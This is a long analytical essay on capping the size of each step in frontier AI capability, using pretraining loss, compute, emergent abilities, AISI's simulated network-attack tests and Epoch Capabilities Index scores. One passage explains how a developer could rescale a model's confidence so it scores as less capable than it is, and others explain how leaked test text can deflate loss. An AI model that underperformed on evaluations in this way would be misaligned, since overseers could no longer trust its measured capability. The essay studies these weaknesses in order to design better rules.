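Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon also published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, the model described above. That is close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He could compare the two because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test text and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the statement, which thezvi quotes, Suleyman calls that access a special case.

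The tokenizer matters because L is an average per token. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "total" into two pieces, so that "return total;" has four tokens instead of three. If this model gives the whole line the same probability as the first did, the summed penalty is still 2.30, but the average falls from 0.77 to 0.58. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, therefore warns against comparing models with different vocabularies.

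Suleyman suggests that developers may have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

bits per byte = (n × L) / (B × ln 2)

B is the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts the penalty into bits. "return total;" is 13 bytes long, so both models score 2.30 / (13 × 0.693), or about 0.26, regardless of how many tokens they use.

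Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the result still depends on the text. A model that has seen much similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model that has seen mostly prose. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticised the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single body of text, because any such text mixes many kinds of language. Its benchmark measures a model's fit to 546 English and code domains separately. A regulator could do the same, but would have to decide how much weight to give each domain. A cap on the average might allow a large improvement in one dangerous field if the others changed little.

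The text also has to stay secret. If it leaks into the training data, the loss falls without any gain in ability. A developer that wanted a looser limit could also train its reference model on similar material, which would lower the loss from which the next step begins.

These problems are most serious for a rule that measures from the best model anywhere, because every developer would need comparable scores, probably from an outside tester that holds the text. If each company measures from its own last model, it only has to test two of its own models on the same text. Thezvi argues that comparisons within a single model family matter most at first, and that publication should not wait for a common standard. He wants Anthropic to publish its figures too, but notes that it may face legal obstacles until at least 14 December because it has just gone public.

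### The flat stretch in the curve

One weakness Pachocki lists for his metric is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Pretraining loss measures the base model, so it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

Pretraining loss can hide much of the progress between models, as OpenAI's own curve shows. By thezvi's reading of the graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in log-perplexity, and GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5. During those years, according to Epoch AI, GPT-4 lost its lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 later topped for a little over three months. The rise in capability scores that Ho and colleagues recorded also came between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

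A shortage of chips, along with the shift to post-training, helps explain the flat stretch. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run on the old growth trend would have needed at least 200,000 of them. The curve then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

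The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact. Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that it is. Thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The tokenizer could also introduce error. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the curve is adjusted for the change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average penalty per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch could therefore hide some real progress in pretraining. Even so, the curve would still omit the gains from reasoning.

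### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because nobody could predict every token of a real codebase with certainty. The lowest reachable value, E in the scaling law, depends on the text, and Pachocki says OpenAI does not know what it is. He expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this value.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) offers one way to see why. The essay links lower log-perplexity to longer survival in a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine's text from a person's. Each token gives an ideal judge roughly L − E of evidence on average, so a judge who needs a fixed amount of evidence to decide must read a length of text proportional to 1/(L − E). The table applies this to a 0.05 reduction in loss, from 0.76 to 0.71, under four hypothetical values of the floor E.

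| Floor, E | L − E before the step | L − E after the step | Increase in the length the judge must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 45% |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 83% |

These percentages show that a fixed d can permit steps of very different sizes, and that a regulator could not tell how large a step it was permitting without knowing E. To keep the steps equal, d would have to shrink as models improved, but nobody knows by how much. The percentages do not measure danger, because imitating text for longer is not the same as hacking or doing research.

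### Confidence and accuracy

PYMNTS reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument in detail. The paper predates Pachocki's proposal by months and concerns choosing between models, not limiting development.

Their first result is a proof that a model can fail a task with little effect on its average loss. Suppose a model of the usual transformer type copies a long string of zeros correctly and with confidence. If the last zero is changed to a one and the string is long enough, the model will still write a zero at the end. This mistake barely raises the average loss, because a penalty of 10 on one token in 1,000 adds only 0.01. A single wrong character can likewise ruin a program or a proof, so a model could become much more reliable while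 its loss barely changed.

The second result concerns confidence. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its log-perplexity is

L = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 percent of the time and 80 percent confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85 percent of the time but 99 percent confident has a worse loss, 0.70, because the loss function penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

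Veličković and colleagues tested how often this happens by training a small transformer to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower log-perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst log-perplexities.

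This evidence is at most suggestive for a cap on frontier models. The experiment used a toy task. OpenAI also measures loss on code, and its models were trained on large amounts of code, so OpenAI's situation is closer to the one where the measure worked. But the abilities that worry people most, such as solving problems nobody has solved, are further from the training data.

Under this formula, a developer can also cheat easily by rescaling a model's outputs to raise its confidence without changing its preferred answers. If the model that is right 80 percent of the time becomes 95 percent confident, its log-perplexity rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and it looks less capable than it is. An inspector could undo this by searching for the rescaling that gives the lowest loss, but would need access to the model's probabilities, not just the final number.

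### A cap of 0.05 per generation

OpenAI's and Microsoft's published loss values give a rough idea of what a cap would have done. Suppose no new model may have a loss more than 0.05 below that of its reference model.

| Step | Fall in log-perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | Fails |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | Small, on thezvi's reading of the graph | Passes |
| A model at 0.80 to the one at 0.76 | 0.04 | Passes |
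| A model at MAI-2 Base's level (0.819) to one at 0.76 | 0.059 | Fails |
| The model at 0.76 to one at 0.70 | 0.06 | Fails |

The cap would have required an intermediate model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and would require another before the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities. But it would have allowed a developer to go from a loss of 0.80 to 0.76 in one step, even though models began to solve open mathematics problems at 0.76. A developer could get from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 in five permitted steps. Whether new abilities appear suddenly, or only seem to because of how people score the tests, is a separate question.

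A cap of 0.02 would split the step from 0.80 to 0.76 in two. A modest change of tokenizer could shift the loss by 0.05, which is more than the cap, so the regulator would have to hold the tokenizer constant or use bits per byte. Neither cap would have done much to limit the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, because most of the gains came after pretraining.

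## Abrupt capability jumps under a compute cap

Better algorithms let capability grow faster than compute on average. A separate objection to compute caps concerns single abilities, which may arrive all at once while the average moves slowly. The argument runs as follows:

1. A compute cap keeps each step safe only if a small increase in training compute brings a small increase in what a model can do.
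2. Some abilities appear abruptly as compute grows.
3. Therefore a compute cap can permit an unsafe step.

The conclusion follows only if "abruptly" means "within one permitted step". The width of a jump is the factor by which compute must grow for an ability to go from absent to reliable. If the width is 10 and the cap allows each model twice the compute of the last, three models will fall partway through the change, and their developer can watch the ability grow. If the width is 1.5, the whole jump fits inside one step. The ability must also be dangerous, and many abilities, such as unscrambling words, are not.

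The first premise is slightly too strong. Even if a compute cap cannot split a single jump into smaller steps, it may still limit how many jumps occur in one new model, which would make each model easier to study.

### Emergent abilities

The second premise owes much of its influence to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays near random guessing and then rises sharply. Extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the rise.

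GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP but needed 3.1 × 10^23 to add four- or five-digit numbers. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and more compute.

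However, the two largest versions of GPT-3 in Wei and colleagues' list differ more than 13-fold in training compute, and the two largest versions of PaLM differ nearly ninefold. With gaps this wide, a graph cannot show whether an ability appeared over one doubling of compute or over the whole gap. A developer under a cap of 1.58 times per generation would need five generations to cover the gap between the two PaLM models. The 2022 results therefore support the objection to a cap of tenfold or looser, but provide little evidence about a twofold cap.

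*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers also call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Such an ability may still grow gradually.

### The scoring objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by the way they scored the tests. Suppose that the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with scale. If an answer has L tokens and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, then

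accuracy ≈ p^L

When L is large, this stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with size. The original tests were also too short to catch the small models' rare successes. With more questions, even those models beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

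More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two strict scoring rules. With so many combinations of tasks, scoring rules and model families, a few apparent jumps would turn up by chance anyway. Schaeffer and his co-authors even produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

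Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that prediction error was already falling in models whose scores still looked random. They argued that strict scoring cannot explain why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning suddenly become better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases of emergence are mirages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

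### When only the finished task matters

The formula also applies to a task with many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model completes each with the same reliability, and any single failure ruins the result.

| Reliability per step | Steps right, on average, out of 50 | Chance of finishing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.975 | 48.8 | 28% |
| 0.9875 | 49.4 | 53% |
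| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the last, the model gets 10 percent more steps right and becomes more than a hundred times as likely to finish the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly finds that once reliability is high, small gains per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. The paper's experiments also show that assuming constant reliability is too simple, because real models' reliability changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

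Schaeffer and colleagues would call the right-hand column a distorted view of the smooth improvement in the middle one, but the right-hand column is often the one that matters to a regulator. An intruder who completes only 45 of the 50 steps needed to move a bank's money steals nothing. If harm depends on finishing, all-or-nothing scoring measures the harm correctly, and the danger does rise abruptly. The open mathematics problems that OpenAI's models began to solve at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 are also all-or-nothing, because one false step invalidates a proof.

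An attack can do harm without fully succeeding. An intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen passwords, and a human expert can take over where a model fails. Repeated attempts also make the risk rise more gradually as models improve. If each attempt has about a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try 200 times without being noticed has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model with 0.90 reliability per step is therefore already dangerous to a victim who does not monitor its network.

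The scoring argument does change how much warning people get. If reliability per step improves smoothly, testers who measure it can anticipate success on the whole task while such success is still rare.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured both average progress and full completion on a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

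By the number of steps, this was an improvement of about 38 percent. By completed attacks, it was something no model had done before.

The result fits the compounding formula only loosely. A model that stopped at its first failure would need a reliability of about 0.953 per step to average 16 steps, and about 0.976 to average 22. At those reliabilities, it would finish 22 percent and 46 percent of its attempts, respectively. The real models finished less often, which suggests that a few steps are much harder than the rest, though ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. Ten attempts are also too few to show that Opus 4.6 could not finish, because a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would fail all ten about one time in nine. The change from 0 to 3 completed attempts may therefore look more abrupt than it was, for the same reason that short tests made the small GPT-3 models look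 incapable.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a copy of the weights saved partway through training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI remarks that notable jumps do not always require a new model release. A rule that counted only new pretraining runs as generations would not have treated this checkpoint as a step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not unique to one company's methods.

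AISI gives no training compute for these models, so its results cannot show whether a cap would have permitted the step. The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders, the models started with access to it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A defended network would require more steps or higher reliability, which would delay the jump and probably make it steeper.

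Developers cannot avoid such jumps just by leaving hacking out of the training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working autonomously.

### Newer evidence on emergence

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. A researcher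 who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump wherever the result switched from one group to the other.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced strict accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring does not explain them. They also appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers made 80 copies of the model, randomly reset the last layer of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others never did. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

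This is a problem for any compute cap, including a complete freeze. If the reference model landed in the unsuccessful group, its successor can gain the ability with exactly the same compute. Larger models may have less of this variation in the skills researchers have tested, but training a frontier model 80 times to check would be too expensive.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured the width of a jump in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied a family of small language models with checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps over 143,000 steps of training. In one task, the model is given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to supply the missing 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, an interval of 0.7 percent of the training run. The rise coincided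 with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses for its next prediction. When they copied the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, they recovered most of the improvement.

No practical compute cap could split a jump that narrow into smaller steps. But these models had at most 410 million parameters, and the skill was predicting one token. A useful ability probably draws on many such skills. It will grow gradually if the skills emerge at different times and each contributes something, but if it needs all of them at once, it will appear suddenly when the last one emerges.

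Reinforcement learning can also produce jumps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented language, so that it could not have seen solutions before. The original model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model never produced one. The researchers therefore gave partial credit first, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

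Each step involved 768 attempts, for a total of about 346,000 over the plateau. Even if every attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the compute would be well under 1 percent of what pretraining on several trillion tokens requires. The experiment shows that such a jump can happen, but it used a small model, artificial puzzles, and a carefully staged reward.

How often abilities jump is much less clear. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment's set-up could alter the trend completely. The other 61 percent include cases where larger models do worse, so not all of them are jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that carefully chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity. These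 studies concern ordinary benchmarks, and the share of dangerous abilities that appear abruptly could be higher or lower.

### Scale, training methods and tools

A jump in capability can come from more compute, a new training method, or something people add to a finished model. A compute cap affects these sources very differently.

| Source of the jump | Example | Extra training compute | What a compute cap can see |
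|---|---|---|---|
| More scale with the same method | PaLM's success at comparing word meanings | Nearly 9 times | The whole increase, which it can divide into smaller steps |
| A new training method | Reasoning models such as o1-preview | Can be small | The operations, but not how much each one achieves |
| Tools, prompts and inference compute | Adding large numbers step by step | None | Nothing |

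Reasoning models are the clearest case of a new method. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, and it scores about 7 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits o1 with first showing that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning at scale. Other developers soon followed, including DeepSeek with R1.

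Researchers disagree about what this kind of training does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that it mostly activates abilities already latent in the base model, whereas Sun and colleagues present solving their puzzles as an ability the base model lacked. A compute cap misses the gain in either case, as it would have with GPT-5. If the abilities were latent, the earlier model was more dangerous than its tests suggested, so the reference point was wrong from the start.

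A cap that counts reinforcement learning will still allow a great deal of it at first. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. A cap of 2 allows 202 units for the next model. If pretraining stays at 100, the developer can spend 102 on reinforcement learning, a 102-fold increase in one step. Even a cap of 1.58 would allow an increase of about 60-fold.

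A compute cap would slow the use of a new method more than its discovery. This effect matters most when there is a compute overhang. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns that an overhang can build up during a lull in AI progress, and that a new method can then draw on all of it at once.

Tools and prompts can improve a model's capabilities without changing its training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with scale. In AISI's network simulation, models completed more steps when AISI let them use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

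These sources can also combine. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason in steps helped only models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. A prompt that didn't help the last model may therefore help the next one a great deal, even if the two differ only slightly in training compute.

### Smaller steps, checkpoint tests and safety margins

The simplest reply to the objection is to make r smaller, which works well for jumps that come from compounding. Suppose that each permitted step halves the error rate on the 50-step task. The chance of finishing then rises from 0.5 percent to 8, 28 and 53 percent, as in the first four rows of the earlier table. No generation gains more than about 25 percentage points, and the second model's 8 percent success rate is already a warning. Testers could still miss it, because a model with that success rate will fail ten attempts in a row more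 than two times in five.

Smaller compute steps make a capability jump more gradual only if the jump spans a compute range wider than r, the largest factor by which the cap lets compute grow from one model to the next. If the jump is narrower, smaller steps can only reduce the number of jumps that arrive together. If abilities appear at points spread evenly over the logarithm of compute, doubling compute brings about 15 percent as many new abilities as increasing it a hundredfold. This helps a team that has to study each new model, but it does not make any single jump less abrupt.

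A developer could also test checkpoints during training and stop if something dangerous appears. These tests give advance warning only if the jump takes longer than the interval between them. Sun and colleagues' model would have looked incapable in every test for 450 steps and might have been nearly perfect in the next one. A test can still catch a faster jump afterward, which may be enough if the developer has kept the model isolated and can stop before anyone uses it. But the ability has to be visible at that stage, and it often isn't before post-training. Checkpoint tests handle the problem of random seeds better than comparisons between generations do, because they are done on the same run that produced the new model.

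The third option is to leave a safety margin by stopping while test results are still well short of the dangerous level. This can cope with a narrow jump, but only if developers know how large a jump one step could bring. AISI's results show how easily they could guess wrong. Suppose a rule had allowed developers to advance another step from any model that averaged no more than half of the attack's 32 steps. Opus 4.6 would have qualified, and the next model could have been Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

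A margin also works only if some score rises before the jump. Partial credit often provides one, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. It was less helpful in Sun and colleagues' experiment. When they rewarded only partial success, the partial score levelled off after about 100 steps, while the model completed fewer than one puzzle in 10,000. That score would have given little sign of the jump that followed when they changed the reward.

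## Benchmark gains and capability indices as the measure of the step

A compute cap doesn't limit gains from better methods, and a cap on pretraining loss doesn't cover what developers add after pretraining. A cap on test results would cover gains from any source, provided the tests detect them. A commenter on the 2023 post that proposed the 0.2 OOMs target suggested capping the yearly rise in average performance across a basket of leading benchmarks at a fixed percentage. The commenter pointed out that developers already rank their models on such tests, so there are plenty of past results to calibrate the limit. As an increment limit, the rule might let each generation score up to 5 percentage points higher than its reference model.

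### Why five points is not a fixed amount

A five-point gain on a benchmark removes a larger share of a model's failures when its score is already high. A model that improves from 50 to 55 percent fails 45 tasks in a hundred instead of 50, while one that improves from 94 to 99 percent fails one instead of six.

| Step in score | Share of errors removed | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
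| 50% to 55% | 10% | 1.2 times |
| 75% to 80% | 20% | 1.3 times |
| 94% to 99% | 83% | 6.3 times |

(The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

Counting the errors removed would not adequately measure the step either, because the value of a gain depends on the task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it is almost perfect, with a system that tries to make scientific breakthroughs, whose first few successes could be transformative. A higher success rate would only be a bonus for the second system.

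A cap on relative growth has the opposite problem. If scores may rise by at most 5 percent of their current value, a model that scores 2 percent may reach only 2.1 percent. On a 50-task test, the model would break the limit by solving one more task.

### Saturated, leaked and faulty tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that each took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop. The software company Vellum, relaying OpenAI's results table, reports scores of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. The test has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points, and the gap between the top two models is about four problems. A successor to Astra can gain at most 2.4 points, so a 5-point cap on this test would permit any successor. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate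 within one to three years.

The test also contained errors. Digital Applied (2026), a trade blog, reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed 7. Across all tiers, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42 percent). If the grader would have accepted no answer to the seven removed problems, a model that solved all the others would have scored 86 percent on the old version and 100 percent on the new one, a 14-point rise with no change in the model. A regulator can avoid this by retesting the reference model on the corrected version, if the developer still has that model.

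SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software bugs, shows why a single test is a poor basis for a cap. The bugs and their repairs come from public projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training, and its score alone does not show how much is due to programming skill. The test also favours some developers over others. Ho and colleagues predicted each model's score on it from the model's results across many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code.

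Rebuilding a test can expose leaked answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on an Italian technology company's blog, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of software exploits, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new items may also have been harder, so leaks may not explain the whole drop. The timing of a leak also matters for an increment limit. If answers leak between two generations, the step looks too large, but if the reference model already had them, the scores can hide a real gain by its successor.

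### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index reduces the dependence on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) currently combines 41 benchmarks, and it can compare models that have never taken the same one. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues. They give every model m an ability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

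The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Each benchmark has its own slope α. If the slope is steep, a small gain in ability near the benchmark's difficulty raises the score a lot, but outside that narrow range the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models.

An invented example shows how the index connects tests. All slopes are 1.

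| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not taken | 73% |

On the logistic curve, a score of 88 percent puts the middle model 2 units above the easy test, and a score of 27 percent puts it 1 unit below the hard one. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. The old model is level with the easy test and the new model is 1 unit above the hard test, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

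Real results never agree this neatly, so a computer has to find the values that fit best. It starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty keeps the values from becoming extreme. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

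The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

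In Ho and colleagues' estimates that distance is 0.84 units, so 5 ECI points are about 0.21 units. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, a gain of that size raises a score from 50 to 55 percent, or from 94 to 95 percent. On a benchmark five times as steep, it raises a score from 50 to 74 percent. The index removes the most obvious defect of percentage points by giving the last few points on a test more weight than those in the middle.

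### Why old scores change

All the abilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together, so a new result can change the estimated abilities of models that nobody has retested. If a new model does unexpectedly well on a hard benchmark, the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and slope change, and so do the estimated abilities of the other models tested on it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. Those estimates will therefore tend to change when the frontier advances.

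Fixing two models at 130 and 150 does not hold the others in place. Suppose a model has a raw ability of 3.15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The model's ECI is

150 + 20 × (3.15 − 2.65) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 161.9

If new data raise only GPT-5's raw ability, to 2.75, the same formula gives the other model a score of 158.5. That is a drop of more than 3 points, although the estimate of that model's own raw ability did not change.

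*Four Models, Three Points Apart*, early coverage from Tech Jacks Solutions, put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159. By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI had it at 161.7. That 2.7-point revision is more than half of a 5-point cap. Changes in method can also move scores. AIgazine reports that Epoch AI once scored each configuration of a model separately but now uses the model's best result across settings.

Other indices have the same problem. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, the testing company Artificial Analysis said on the day of Astra's launch that the model performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, on its Intelligence Index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gain of 6 points. The most likely explanation for the difference is a change in the index. Under a cap of 5 points, Astra would have passed at launch and failed within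 a week.

### A cap of 5 ECI points

Suppose no new model may score more than 5 ECI points above its reference model. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. If OpenAI's reference model is GPT-5.5 Pro, whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limit depends on the edition of the index.

| Reference | Its ECI | Step to Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one earlier edition | 161.3 | 5.7 | Fails |
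| GPT-5.5 Pro, edition of 1 September | 161.7 | 5.3 | Fails |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, same edition as Astra | 162 | 5.0 | Passes |
| Best rival model, same edition as Astra | 165 | 2.0 | Passes |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and both numbers are rounded. If the true values are between 166.5 and 167.5 for Astra and between 161.5 and 162.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the step is between 4 and 6 points. A rule would have to specify the edition and the number of decimal places.

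Such a rule would also have to define "last model". GPT-5.6 Sol came out after GPT-5.5 Pro but scored 0.65 points lower in the September edition. If that gap persisted, the step from Sol to Astra would be about 5.7 points, so Astra would fail a rule that measured from OpenAI's most recent model and pass one that measured from its best.

Measurement error is at least as large a problem. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is wider than the permitted step of 5 points. The uncertainty about the difference between two models may be smaller, because errors in estimating a benchmark's difficulty affect both scores. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by recomputing the index on 500 random resamples of its data. A regulator could calculate the step in each resample and find a breach only if the step exceeded the limit in, say, 95 percent of them. That would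 protect developers from being found in breach by chance, but it would also let through many steps somewhat larger than 5 points.

The September table also shows what the cap would have done to earlier models, with all the scores taken from a single edition.

| New model | Step from the developer's best earlier model | Step from the best earlier model anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
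| Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.01 | −0.1 |
| Meta's Muse Spark (April 2026) | 19.5 | −6.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 4.8 | 0.8 |

A cap measured from each developer's own best model would have stopped Meta from catching up in one release, and Opus 4.6 would have put Anthropic a hundredth of a point from the limit. The cap would have had very little effect if measured from the best model anywhere. Between GPT-4 and August 2026, only o1-mini, o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, exceeded the previous best by more than 5 points. The best score rose by almost 20 points in the eighteen months after o1, but no single step exceeded 3.2 points because several companies were releasing models in turn.

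The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so 5 points is about four months of progress. A cap of 2 or 3 points would have required more intermediate models, but it would be even further within the measurement error.

These comparisons cover only models that Epoch AI could score. A developer can also calculate an index for models it has not released, as Anthropic does. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes an internal version that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few tests link the internal data to the public data, so the internal scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. A rule that measures each step from the best model by any developer could not use them.

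### Does capability have a scale?

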